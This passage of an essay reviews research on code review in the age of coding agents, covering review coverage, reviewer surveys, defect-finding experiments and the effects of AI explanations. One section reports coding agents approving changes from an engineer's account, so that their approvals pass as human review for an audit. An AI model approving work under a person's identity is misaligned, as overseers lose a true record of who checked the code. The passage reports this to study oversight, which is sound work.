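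This is the best evidence in the study for Monperrus's position, since people reviewed changes much less thoroughly without any visible collapse in quality. But a team reverts a change only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best fix. Ines would probably have corrected her change with another one, because reverting it would have made the clinic's doctors start missing patients again.

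Percentages can also hide a problem when the number of changes grows. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, while all changes increased by a factor of 1.8. Bug fixes per developer increased by a factor of 2.6, more than any other type of change. Without access to the company's list of reported problems, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing up old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. AI tools also write more consistent titles for changes, which makes fixes easier to recognise and may exaggerate the increase.

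The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they leave open whether it is declining slowly. The revert rate may have stayed stable because human review never prevented many reverts, because agents now catch what people used to catch, or because the worst faults have not surfaced yet.

### Public repositories of AI developers

To support their proposal for comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when none of their methods detected a coding agent, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

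Human review coverage stayed near 80% throughout for changes without detectable AI use. Coverage of changes with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower when Bodkin and colleagues pooled all changes, but not when they averaged across repositories, giving more weight to those with more active contributors. In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of the AI changes and 78.8% of the others by the pooled count, compared with 78.1% and 78.2% by the weighted average.

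For example, suppose two people in one project merge 900 AI-written changes and colleagues review 10% of them. In another project, twenty people merge 100 such changes and colleagues review 90%. Only 18% of the 1,000 changes were reviewed, but the average weighted by contributors is 83%, because most contributors work on the second project. The first figure better shows how much unreviewed code is going into software, while the second is better for judging whether projects in general treat AI-written code less carefully, and on this evidence they do not.

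Bodkin and colleagues found the clearest decline in human review among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth by June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The decline in review also largely disappears with the other weighting, so it probably comes from a few repositories. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not establish how much these accounts used AI.

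Their other main finding is that reviewers now write far fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, human reviewers left almost four comments on specific lines per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with it.

Much of that drop comes from longer changes. For changes without detectable AI use, dividing the totals by the number of reviewed changes gives an average length of about 370 lines in early 2024 and about 600 in June 2026. Comments per change fell much less, from about 1.45 to 1.1. AI changes also received about 1.1 comments each, though they were longer, averaging about 770 lines.

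Whether that is worrying depends on what the extra lines contain. A reviewer who makes one comment in about 700 lines of program logic has probably examined each line less closely than one who makes one comment in about 250. But the extra lines may be in tool-generated files, which nobody needed to read and which Bodkin and colleagues did not exclude. They also found traces of AI in only about 17% of changes by the end. Many developers use AI without leaving a trace, so the group "without detectable AI use" must contain a lot of AI-written code.

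*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines an extreme case: AI-generated pull requests in popular Python projects that received no written comments. These changes made the code considerably more complex, as measured by the number of separate paths through it, and added problems that automated checkers could detect, yet the projects merged them. The maintainers may have been inattentive, but the record would look the same if they had studied the code and accepted some extra complexity in return for a useful feature. The study could not determine why they accepted the changes, and it calls for research that considers project policies and reviewers' expertise.

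### What reviewers say about their own reviews

Reviewers know some things about their work that the tools don't record. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most of whom had especially heavy reviewing loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. They received 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, though each person answered only some of the questions.

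Of those asked, 35% said that at least half the time they did not review as thoroughly as they wanted. Forty-seven percent said this had become more common since developers began writing code with AI, while 19% said it had become less common. More respondents also reported an increase than a decrease in pressure to review quickly (42% to 13%) and in changes that were too large (60% to 13%), and more found it harder than easier to keep up with the number of reviews (56% to 22%). One interviewee said that lots of people "just rubber stamp PRs", and another said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

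The 35% figure is probably the closest to a direct estimate of how often reviewers knowingly fall short, but it depends on their own standards. A conscientious reviewer may admit to falling short more often than a careless one. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were unhappy with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. The figure also leaves out people like Karl, who were satisfied with a review that missed something important.

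Some of the lost thoroughness may not matter much. In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as a change's design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Someone who leaves formatting and simple mistakes to an AI tool checks fewer things personally but may learn more about why the change exists. Others seem to have made the shift because they had no choice. An interviewee who had been asked to stay in full control described losing the patience to "sit and read line by line".

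Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because people with too much to review turn to AI for help. AI may well help them with each change, since 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But a reviewer who spends a third less time on each change will still spend more time reviewing if the number of changes doubles. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

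### When the author cannot explain the change

Forty-nine percent of respondents said authors had become less able to explain or justify their changes, while 26% thought the opposite. Twenty-four percent met such an author in at least half of their reviews. This matters because asking the author is one of the main ways reviewers come to understand a change.

Suppose an agent had written the clinic's change and Ines had submitted it without reading it. Karl asks whether anything besides the website uses `free_slots`. If Ines had written the code herself, she might have remembered the reception screen, or said that she hadn't checked. Even the second answer would have helped Karl by telling him where to look. Because she hasn't read the code, she can only pass his question to the agent, so Karl is effectively reviewing the change with the agent. The agent might search the code and answer correctly,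 but neither Karl nor Ines could tell from the answer alone whether the search had been complete.

Several people told Newman and colleagues about such exchanges. One had asked an author why they hadn't done something differently and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another had spent a long time trying to coach an agent through the change's author, without success. Reviewers used to read less closely when the author had a record of writing code that worked, but that record is little evidence of the quality of a change the author may not have read. One interviewee now felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as if an intern had written it.

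By 47% to 20%, survey respondents said that descriptions without the necessary context had become less common, presumably because AI writes descriptions readily. They were almost evenly divided on whether not knowing the author's reasoning prevented effective review more often than before. So reviewers now tend to get more written explanation, but less often have an author who can answer follow-up questions.

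### Who does the missing work

If the author has not worked out why a change is right, somebody else has to do so or the change goes in without anyone knowing. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this work "reviewability debt". Their data apparently come from the same survey of 239 practitioners who said they were stricter with AI-written changes. Here, respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its automated tests without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

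| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Reviewers who accept a change without further explanation may still read it, but the answers suggest where they are content to know less. The gap between human-written and AI-written code is largest for refactoring, which is meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged. If the tests passed, half of the respondents would usually accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only a fifth would do so for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues warn that the gaps are upper limits, because the question about AI-written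 changes always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

Respondents also described ways of passing work back to authors. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted the tests of an AI-written change to pass before they reviewed it, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. A vague, generic description made 64.9% of respondents more likely to postpone or skip the review. One respondent used to review by "glancing over boilerplate and test additions" but now examined them closely.

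Reviewers may be growing stricter with the changes they examine while more and more changes pass unexamined. That would reconcile the stricter reviewing described above with the decline in review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The comparison within that company also suggests this, since reviewers wrote more comments on AI-labelled changes and took longer to review them.

Refusing to review is easier in an open-source project than at a company. An open-source maintainer can leave a stranger's vague pull request unopened for months, but an employee who does that to a colleague holds up the team's work. Some managers also count merged changes, and one developer at Microsoft mentioned having to merge three a week. Under that pressure, approving is often the easiest choice for both author and reviewer, and whoever has to repair the change later must work out how it works.

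### Approvals that agents submit

Counts of human reviews rely on the assumption that an approval from a person's account came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a three-engineer London start-up that builds loan-analysis software. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a business controls its systems and data. As evidence, it planned to show that someone other than the author had approved every change and that the required tests had passed.

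All 263 changes that people or their agents merged into the main version of the code between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Most of the 71 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. On GitHub, each looked as if one person had approved another person's change in the ordinary way.

Manji made some of these decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, but left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so he cannot say how many of the 71 approvals involved human judgment.

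Such approvals could distort the larger studies. He and colleagues identified bots by their account names, email addresses, repetitive text and patterns of activity. These methods may miss an agent that writes varied text from an employee's account. If that happened at their company, the true share of changes that humans reviewed was below 68%.

Written comments are also becoming less reliable evidence of close reading. One of the two other engineers at Bashi AI has AI agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings, reads the draft and decides whether to post it. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A researcher counting comments would class all eight as substantive reviews, but the record does not show how closely the engineer had checked them. This also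 happens outside small start-ups. In the Microsoft survey, 23% of those asked about their use of AI had it post review comments automatically, without editing them, and 13% posted AI comments by hand without editing them.

Some approvals that look careless are harmless. GitHub can cancel an approval when the author updates the change, and at Bashi AI it cancelled 106 approvals in less than three weeks. In 29 of those cases, the update only brought in other people's work from the main branch. Approving the same proposed change again takes "close to zero effort", according to one engineer, and there is no reason it should take more. A count of quick approvals without comments would include these along with the negligent ones.

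A change can also be merged without a correction its reviewer asked for. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that a wrong figure, which could pass as valid, be corrected first. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the correction. The engineer had understood and explained the problem, but the merge rule required only an approval. Requesting changes would have blocked both merges.

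Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only people's approvals satisfy the rule, and stating what a person's approval means. At Bashi AI, he says, it means that the person has checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they have read all of it. The engineer who works with review agents reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Separate accounts would show that this engineer, not an agent, had approved the change, but not which lines the engineer had skipped.

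## Whether reviewers who understand more find more defects

Unread lines and silent approvals let defects through only if closer reading would have caught them. Bacchelli and Bird argued that reviewers would catch more if they understood more, but their evidence was mainly programmers' reports that they give deeper feedback on files they know. Experimenters can check this by planting defects in a change, giving it to reviewers and counting what they find. So far they have mostly varied things related to understanding, such as the size of a change or the order of its files. Nobody seems to have taught some reviewers more about the code than others and then compared how many defects each group found.

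### Understanding the code and noticing the defect

Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) hypothesize in *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* that to find a defect, a reviewer has to understand the relevant code and also notice a "trigger", a piece of code that prompts the objection. Karl lacked the understanding, but a colleague who knew that reception used the same function could still have skimmed past the line that emptied reception's screen.

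If both conditions are necessary, the chance of finding a defect is the chance of understanding the relevant code multiplied by the chance of then noticing the trigger. Suppose reviewers understand the relevant code 40% of the time and, when they do, notice the defect half the time. They find 20% of defects, and doubling how often they understand the code raises this to 40%. But if they notice only one in ten defects in code they understand, the same improvement raises the share they find from 4% to 8%. The benefit of better understanding therefore depends on how attentive reviewers are.

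The hypothesis is too strict for simple defects, since anyone can spot a misspelled message. Nor does every part of a change need the same care. At the German software company in that study, simple rules could have excused reviewers from reading 25% of the parts of their changes, at the cost of about 1% of their remarks. (This counts only remarks that reviewers made, so it doesn't show whether the excluded parts contained defects that everyone had missed.)

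### Three changes to a text editor

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports the most detailed experiment. Fifty people, nearly all of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers that none of them had worked on. The small change had 31 lines of new code with three defects. The two large ones had 490 lines with nine defects and 233 lines with ten. The researchers had planted most of the defects.

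Six of the 22 defects were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer has to combine information from several parts of the code to find them. In the small change, for example, a function takes a column's old position followed by its new one, but code in another file passes them in the opposite order, so a reviewer can only spot the mistake by looking at both.

If understanding helps reviewers find any kind of defect, it should help with delocalized ones. Baum and colleagues measured participants' working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, by having them memorise letters between sums. Among the 45 who took this test, people with better working memory tended to find more delocalized defects (Kendall's tau = 0.24) but not more of the other defects (−0.01). Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.24 means that the person with the better memory found more delocalized defects in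 about 62% of pairs of participants, compared with 50% by chance.

Working memory helps people understand code but is not the same as understanding it, so this evidence is indirect. It does fit Bacchelli and Bird's explanation, because the ability to connect pieces of code was correlated only with finding defects that require connecting them. Time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor, with about one more defect found for every additional 15 minutes, but slower reviewers may have understood the code better or just looked at more of it.

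Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change but only 35% of those in the large ones. Because the small and large changes contained different defects, Baum and colleagues also followed a single kind, swapped values like the column positions above. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants found the swap. Of the 25 who received the 490-line change as their first large review, only nine found the first of its two swaps, and all nine had also found the swap in the small change. Another ten had found the swap in the small change but missed the first one in the 490-line change. Those ten could evidently recognize a swap, so their misses had something to do with the larger change.

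A larger change gives reviewers more to understand, but also more to read. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether participants were overloaded or had put in less effort. Tiredness was probably not the main reason, since people who reviewed the 490-line change last found its swaps about as often as those who reviewed it earlier.

The researchers came closest to varying understanding itself when they rearranged the large changes so that related pieces of code appeared either next to each other or scattered. After each review, participants answered questions about what they had read. One group of 18 reviewed two large changes, one in a good order and the other in a bad order, with each file kept whole in both. They answered 67% of the questions correctly and found 9.1 defects an hour with the good order, compared with 57% and 6.3 with the bad one. Two other groups reviewed changes in different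 pairs of orders, and neither their comprehension nor the number of defects they found per hour differed much between orders.

The one rearrangement that seemed to improve understanding also seemed to help people find defects, as we would expect if understanding matters. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer than the 60 participants it needed.

Understanding should matter most for defects that depend on code outside the change, like the one on the receptionists' screen. The experiment also left these out. Participants could see the changed functions but not the rest of jEdit, and the researchers made sure that nobody needed the rest to find any of the 22 defects.

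### The same defect in the first file or the last

Reviewers sometimes miss defects they would have no trouble understanding. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files with one defect in the first file and another in the last. The order of the two defects was random. One was in a function that calculates discounts. According to the comment above the function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checks for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program overcharge for shipping to the United Kingdom.

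| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, and most said a file's position had not affected what they found.

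Moving a file does not make its code harder to understand, so this experiment varied attention. Participants may have understood the last file less well because they gave it less time, but Fregnan and colleagues did not test their comprehension. Even in the first file, 39% of participants missed a contradiction between a comment and the code a few lines below it. Noticing it required no knowledge of a wider system, so a lack of such knowledge cannot explain why they missed it.

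Reading order can also shift attention from one kind of file to another. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which 93 developers did more than 150 reviews. Developers who read the tests first found a larger proportion of the defects in the tests than those who began with the main code, and the same proportion of the defects in the main code. If reading the tests first gave them a better idea of what the code should do, it did not help them find more defects in the main code.

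### Reviewers who understood little

In 2022, researchers published an experiment that used the same three jEdit changes and the same comprehension questions with 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India. A third reviewed as they liked. Others used either an 18-item checklist or a guided version that led them through the code one class and one function at a time. The researchers expected both aids to reduce cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory.

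The aids made little consistent difference. The plain checklist seemed to help with one of the large changes and the guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, but the developers found so few defects that any effect was hard to detect. In the small change, developers who reported a higher cognitive load found more defects, presumably because they were trying harder. A checklist tells reviewers what to look for but does not explain the code, so this experiment varied guidance rather than understanding.

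Its low scores are more informative when set beside those of the earlier participants. The figures below average the two large changes, except in the last row:

| | Participants of Baum and colleagues | Developers at the outsourcing company |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | about 62% | about 41% |
| Defects found | 35% | about 5% |
| Defects found in the small change | 59% | 12.5% |

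The earlier participants, who understood the changes better, found far more defects than the developers in India. But the groups differed in many other ways. Most of the earlier participants reviewed code every week, while more than 70% of the developers in India did not commonly review code. The earlier participants had volunteered, the better reviewers among them had a chance of a cash prize, and many weaker reviewers had dropped out. Over half of the developers in India had already worked at least eight hours that day. Skill, motivation and tiredness could therefore account for much of the gap.

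In the later group, comprehension was only loosely linked to finding defects. The researchers tried leaving out everyone who had answered none of a change's questions correctly, and were surprised that this excluded several people who had found defects. Perhaps finding those defects required little understanding, or these developers understood the code around the defect but not the parts the questions covered.

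Cause and effect can also run the other way, because looking for defects is one way to learn how code works. In another experiment, developers who found more defects during an inspection were later more successful at adding unrelated features to the code. Participants said that the inspection had given them an understanding they would not otherwise have had. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers who spent longer scanning the whole code before looking at the details found the defect sooner. This result is also ambiguous, because the scan may have given them a useful overview, or good reviewers may just tend to scan first.

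These experiments make it likely that understanding helps reviewers find defects that span several pieces of code. They also show that reviewers miss many defects for other reasons, and they don't establish how many more defects reviewers would find with a given improvement in understanding.

### Whether tests are the better tool

Some programmers conclude that code review is the wrong way to look for serious bugs. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) used data and their own experience at Microsoft to argue that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change. They also argued that effective reviewing requires people with particular skills and that its social side matters.

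Their best-known figure is that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post on Entropic Thoughts, objects that this percentage doesn't measure the share of defects that reviews catch. The same objection applies to Bacchelli and Bird's 14%.

Reviews may miss important bugs because reviewers know too little about the code, which would fit the point about particular skills. If so, teams should choose reviewers who know the system, or teach it to the reviewers they have. Or people may be bad at spotting bugs even in code they understand, in which case teams should put the effort into tests. *What Is Code Review For?*, a programmer's essay on blog.glyph.im, takes the second position. It argues that people tire, cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time, and do not reliably see bugs they aren't looking for.

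The discount defect supports this position. Two fifths of reviewers missed it under the better of the two conditions, while a test that checked the discount at level 2 would have caught it every time. Tests are less reliable for some other defects. One defect in the jEdit changes could make the program stall when several tasks run at once, and such a defect may appear only when the tasks coincide in a particular way. A test could pass a thousand times without exposing it, but a reviewer might find it by reasoning about the code.

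Review and testing also tend to find different defects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites research in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found made the code harder to maintain without affecting what it did, so tests would not have caught them. Review and testing therefore complement each other, but the finding also suggests that teams cannot rely on reviewers to find most functional bugs.

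The clinic's defect doesn't clearly favour either explanation, because writing a test for it takes the same knowledge of reception as spotting it in review. But once someone has written the test, it checks every later change, whereas a reviewer has to remember reception each time. So tests seem the better place for knowledge a team already has and can state exactly. A reviewer who understands the system may still be the only protection against a side effect nobody has thought of before.

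### What a revert count leaves out

Revert counts miss many of the defects that matter here, so the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output is a poor substitute for experiments.

Suppose a team reverts 20 of every 1,000 changes for various reasons, including managers changing their minds. Its reviewers then start to understand less of the code they review, and the number of serious defects they miss doubles from two per 1,000 changes to four. If the team reverts the change for one in four of these defects, reverts rise only from 20 to 20.5 per 1,000 changes, which nobody would notice.

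Defects that take a long time to appear are the least likely to lead to a revert. If one is found after six months, other code may depend on the change, so the team fixes the defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The company's records also stop too early to include many of these defects. A defect that takes six months to appear would be missing from the records of the changes that had received the least human review.

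Counting reverts also gives each one the same weight, regardless of how much harm the defect did, and leaves out security holes that nobody has discovered.

Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) covers bugs that don't show up in reverts. Qodo used its own AI review engine to look for bugs that had passed review in pull requests and that developers later fixed separately. In some of the projects, the bugs had passed both human and AI review. Qodo blames reviewing changes without the context of the whole codebase. This agrees with Bacchelli and Bird, but Qodo has an interest in the conclusion, and finding bugs afterwards does not show that reviewers with more context would have caught them.

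Counting later bug fixes catches more defects than counting reverts, but it also includes many fixes unrelated to the review. Rahman and colleagues counted later fixes for 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Of the files that came first in a pull request, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth place. Reviewers are unlikely to have missed a bug in more than half of all files, so many of the fixes probably dealt with older bugs or bugs introduced later.

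The same study found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix afterwards. The comments may still have been useful, because complicated files get more comments and have more bugs. Project records in general have this problem, because reviewers choose to focus on the code most likely to go wrong. To find out what understanding contributes, researchers would have to control which reviewers understand the code.

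### An experiment that would settle the question

Such an experiment would randomly give some reviewers more understanding of the code than others, check that they had acquired it, and count the planted defects that each group found. With a working copy of a system like the clinic's, it could run as follows:

1. **Teach.** Developers who have never seen the system are split at random into three groups. One has a half-hour lesson on the parts that the changes will affect. Another has an equally long lesson on a different part, and the third starts reviewing straight away. The unrelated lesson would show whether any benefit comes merely from spending time with the system.
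2. **Test comprehension.** Everyone answers questions about what each change does, why the author made it and what else it affects. Half of each group does this before saying whether the change is sound, and half afterwards, because a question about reception could itself give the defect away.
3. **Review.** Participants review several changes, with the whole codebase open to them. Some changes contain no defect, so that the researchers can count false alarms. Each of the others contains one defect, which is visible in a single place, spread over several parts of the diff, or dependent on code that the diff does not show.
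4. **Count.** The researchers record which defects each participant found, and whether the relevant lines were on the screen.

The lesson would have to state facts about the system without hinting at what to check. It could say "Reception books urgent patients from the same list as the website", because a reviewer would still have to work out what that means for Ines's change. Telling reviewers to "check that reception still works" would turn the experiment into another test of guidance.

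Researchers should compare the groups as they were assigned, rather than comparing participants with high and low comprehension scores. People who score well may also be more skilled or more careful, and either could lead them to find more defects.

If reviewers miss defects because they don't understand the code, the group with the relevant lesson should find many more of the defects that depend on code outside the diff than the other groups do, and about as many of the simple ones. If reviewers are bad at spotting bugs even when they understand the code, this group would answer the questions correctly, look at the right line and still approve the change. A fourth group could spend the same amount of time writing tests, to show whether tests catch more defects.

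The experiment would be feasible but would need many participants. Suppose each participant has one chance to find a particular defect, and the lesson raises the share who find it from 36% to 61%, the same difference as for the discount defect. Researchers would need about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or about 240 per group if the effect were half as large. Recruiting that many professionals is difficult. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, only 106 produced usable reviews.

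An easier first step would be to check, in the data that Baum and colleagues published, whether participants who understood a change better also found more of its defects. The data include answers to comprehension questions, but their table of correlations compares the number of defects found with review time, experience and tiredness, not with those answers. This check would not show whether participants found more defects because they understood the change. The experiment that Estes and colleagues plan should provide similar data for agent-written changes.

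## Whether AI explanations give reviewers understanding or only confidence

No team can give its reviewers a lesson before every change, but an AI tool can explain any change within seconds and answer questions about it. If these explanations gave reviewers the understanding they lack, they might keep up with coding agents without approving changes blindly.

Of the 996 developers who told Newman and colleagues how they use AI in reviews, 79% use it to understand changes or guide their reading, the most common use. In interviews, developers described asking AI for summaries and line-by-line walkthroughs, or asking it specific questions about likely problems. They did so more often when the change was large or the code unfamiliar, which is when reviewers have the most trouble. Most respondents thought AI had improved their reviews.

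Smaller studies report similar opinions. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), developers found AI summaries helpful for understanding unfamiliar code, and eight of them said they read a summary first to work out which part to change. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried a tool that reviewed each change before they opened it and another that answered questions on request. They mostly preferred the advance review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

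But people can be wrong about how well they understand something. If an AI tool had told Karl, "This change hides appointments that start within two hours," he would probably have felt that he understood the change. The summary is accurate, but he would have known no more about the reception screen than before. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to check whether people judge the code more accurately after reading them.

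### Judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks that a condition is true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. For `free_slots`, an assertion could check that every appointment in the result starts at least two hours from now. Some researchers hope people can review a few assertions instead of all the code that has to satisfy them, and AI can write the assertions too.

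*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. The study recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, and used 26 short functions, each with a description and working code. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct result. Each participant saw ten functions with one assertion each, judged whether each assertion described the function's behaviour accurately, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

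Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Because the researchers scored each judgement as right or wrong, random guessing would have done as well on the incorrect assertions. Average confidence was about 4 for both kinds of assertion, and no higher when participants were right than when they were wrong. More experienced programmers were not measurably more accurate.

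One function returned the items that two lists had in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it kept duplicates from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

Participants accepted about 62% of the assertions they saw, although only half of them were correct. So they leaned towards accepting and were also poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one.

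A follow-up study suggests why mistakes got through. Ten other developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. Finding an input for which an assertion fails is the most reliable way to show that it is wrong. Developers used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a problem. When an assertion looked right, they had little reason to search for a counterexample. They relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included seven of their 11 mistakes.

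The incorrect assertions in this experiment would raise false alarms, so a team might notice them once the code ran, but an incomplete assertion gives no such warning. For example, the one suggested for `free_slots` would also hold if the function returned an empty list every time. Participants had some sense of how complete an assertion was, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs it could detect (Spearman's rho = 0.18).

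### What natural-language explanations changed

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in English, and a fifth had none, for comparison. Kaufman and colleagues used AI to write the comments and checked by hand which of four kinds each belonged to. An exact comment had the same meaning as the assertion. An over-specified comment added a condition, an under-specified one left a condition out, and an incorrect one did both.

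Participants were no more accurate with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exact. They also took longer, about 114 seconds with an exact comment compared with 94 with none. Before collecting their data, the researchers had predicted that comments would help.

Participants' odds of judging an assertion correctly were 42% lower with an under-specified comment than with an exact one. Under-specified comments may also be worse than no comment, since participants were right 54% of the time with them and 63% of the time without a comment, but Kaufman and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive. Yet participants were more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5).

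The summary Karl might have read is under-specified in much the same way. It correctly describes the visible part of the change but omits a condition that matters. An attentive reader can notice a comment that contradicts the code more easily than an incomplete one, because nothing in the incomplete comment looks wrong.

This is the best evidence that an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgement, but it covers a narrow kind of explanation. The comments only translated a line of code into English, without giving the purpose of a change or listing the code that depends on it. The functions were also short and self-contained, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. Kaufman and colleagues cite other studies in which extra information did help. In one, assertions that a computer had proved correct improved people's understanding of programs. In another, comments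 helped when experts had guided what the AI should include.

The age of the AI models matters less than one might expect. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) reviewed 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and reported that AI tools often explained code inaccurately or unclearly. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but participants in the experiment did no better even with the exact comments, which contained no mistakes.

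### How many wrong assertions get through

Suppose that an AI tool writes 100 assertions, 20 of which are wrong, and that a reviewer judges them as accurately as the participants did. Kaufman and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their percentages:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct assertions | 59 | 21 |
| 20 wrong assertions | 10 | 10 |

The reviewer accepts 69 assertions, of which 10 are wrong, so reviewing cuts the share of wrong assertions from 20% to about 15%. The reviewer also rejects 31 assertions, about two thirds of which are correct.

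If a fraction *p* of the assertions are wrong, the fraction of accepted assertions that are wrong is 0.51*p* / (0.51*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*)). If only 5% of the AI's assertions are wrong, about 3.5% of the accepted ones are wrong. Better reviewing could achieve roughly the same result. If 20% of the assertions were wrong and a reviewer caught 90% of those instead of 49%, about 3% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

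As AI models improve, the accepted work therefore gets better even if people's judgement does not. Reviewers could easily take this as a sign that they understand the code. The calculation may also overestimate their judgement, because half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and people may be less watchful when only one in twenty is wrong.

### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Reviewers also see AI-written comments that point out possible problems. These comments could help reviewers notice defects they would otherwise miss, or lead them to pay less attention to the rest of the code.

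In an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to errors in the logic. Some reviews started from scratch. Others started from a review by GPT-4. A third group started from a review that listed all the planted problems, which the researchers had written themselves and presented as AI output. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 of each type:

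| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, on average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, on average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who were given GPT-4's reviews kept 89% of the problems it reported, but they found no more of the planted problems than developers who worked alone. GPT-4 identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers added few of the rest. Most of the additional problems in their reviews were minor. The differences in time and confidence were too small to be statistically reliable.

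Developers who started from GPT-4's review looked beyond it to some extent, and their reviews contained on average nearly five problems that GPT-4 had not mentioned. But their comments clustered around the lines it had flagged, while developers who started from scratch commented on more varied parts of the program. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review steered developers' attention. They counted where people wrote comments, though, and someone may read a line carefully without commenting on it.

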